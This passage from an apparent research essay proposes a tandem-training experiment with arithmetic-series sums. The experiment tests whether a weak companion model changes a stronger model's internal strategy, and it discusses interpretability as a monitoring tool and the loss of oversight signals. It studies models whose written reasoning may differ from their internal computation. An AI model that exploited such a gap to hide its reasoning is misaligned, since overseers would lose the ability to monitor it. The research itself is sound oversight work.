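A sparse model would make an unusual companion because people can follow its computation as well as its answers. In this work, though, the researchers kept the dense model fixed and trained the sparse model to match it, so the method helps explain the dense model's strategy but does not change it. Even a good match is established only for the tasks and activity that the researchers tested. Sparse models are also less capable than dense ones of similar size, and the researchers found it hard to scale them up while keeping their circuits readable.

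A complete account of a large model still seems far off. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks compute. The team now favours work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. Anthropic already uses tools that turn internal activity into text as part of its monitoring, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

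Internal tests may also become harder to use. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) lists internal activity among five sources of information that are likely to weaken unless developers act to preserve them. But testing the effect of a companion only requires answering a narrow question about two known strategies, which is much easier than explaining how a model works in general.

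### An experiment with two known strategies

Such an experiment needs a task with two strategies that give the same answers during training but that researchers can tell apart afterwards. One candidate is adding up a list of evenly spaced numbers. For 4, 7, 10, 13, 16, a model can keep a running total (4, 11, 21, 34, 50). It can also add the first and last numbers, multiply by the length of the list and halve the result, which gives 20 × 5 / 2 = 50.

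The capable model would start out using the formula. Its companion would be a small frozen model that can only keep running totals. The two would take random turns writing the totals, as in tandem training, and all the training lists would be evenly spaced. The capable model could write totals that the companion can continue from while still using the formula. For a list that starts 4, 7, 10, 13, applying the formula to those four numbers gives the fourth running total, (4 + 13) × 4 / 2 = 34.

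Researchers would compare three groups of ten training runs, all from the same starting weights:

- One group trains with the companion.
- One trains alone and earns a reward for correct answers.
- One trains alone but learns to write running totals by imitating the companion's text.

The imitation group would show whether any change came from working with the companion or just from learning its wording. Ten runs per group would show how much the strategy varies by chance.

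Unevenly spaced lists reveal which strategy a model uses, because adding the numbers and applying the formula give different totals. For 4, 7, 10, 15, 16, adding gives running totals of 4, 11, 21, 36 and 52, while the formula gives 4, 11, 21, 38 and 50. Each model would answer once with the totals written out and once immediately, without any writing.

Two interventions would then test how the model computes its answer for the original, evenly spaced list. The first replaces the activity that represents the sum of the first and last numbers, 20, with activity from the list 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, where that sum is 26. A model that uses the formula should answer 26 × 5 / 2 = 65. The second replaces the activity that represents the running total after three numbers, 21, with activity from a list beginning 4, 8, 12, where that total is 24. A model that keeps a running total should answer 24 + 13 +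 16 = 53. Before using these interventions on the three groups, researchers would need to find the relevant activity and confirm that changing it has the expected effect in models known to use each strategy.

The table shows the answers expected from the group trained with the companion under each outcome. The last column covers a model that keeps a running total when it writes and uses the formula when it doesn't.

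| Test | The strategy changed | Only the wording changed | The model uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven list, with written totals | 52 | 50 | 52 |
| Uneven list, answered immediately | 52 | 50 | 50 |
| Even list, sum of first and last changed to 26 | 50 | 65 | 50 with writing, 65 without |
| Even list, running total changed to 24 | 53 | 50 | 53 with writing, 50 without |

If the companion made the difference, the group trained with it should differ clearly from both control groups. Suppose eight of the ten companion runs kept a running total in every test, but only one of the ten imitation runs did. If the companion had no effect, a split at least that large in favour of the companion group would occur about three times in a thousand. Answers that fit neither strategy would mean that the models were using a third.

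The companion's mistakes could distort the result. If it writes 35 where the total should be 34, a model that continues the running total ends at 51 and loses the reward, while a model that uses the formula still writes 50 and gets the reward. An unreliable companion could therefore strengthen the strategy it was supposed to replace, so researchers should repeat the experiment with companions that make different numbers of mistakes.

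Researchers should also vary the length of the lists. A model can add up five numbers internally, so it may not depend on the totals it writes. If the list is too long to add up internally, a model that keeps a running total would have to use the written totals, while a model that uses the formula would still need only the first and last numbers and the length. If training with the companion changed the model's strategy on long lists but not on short ones, that would support the idea that the companion affects only computation done in the text.
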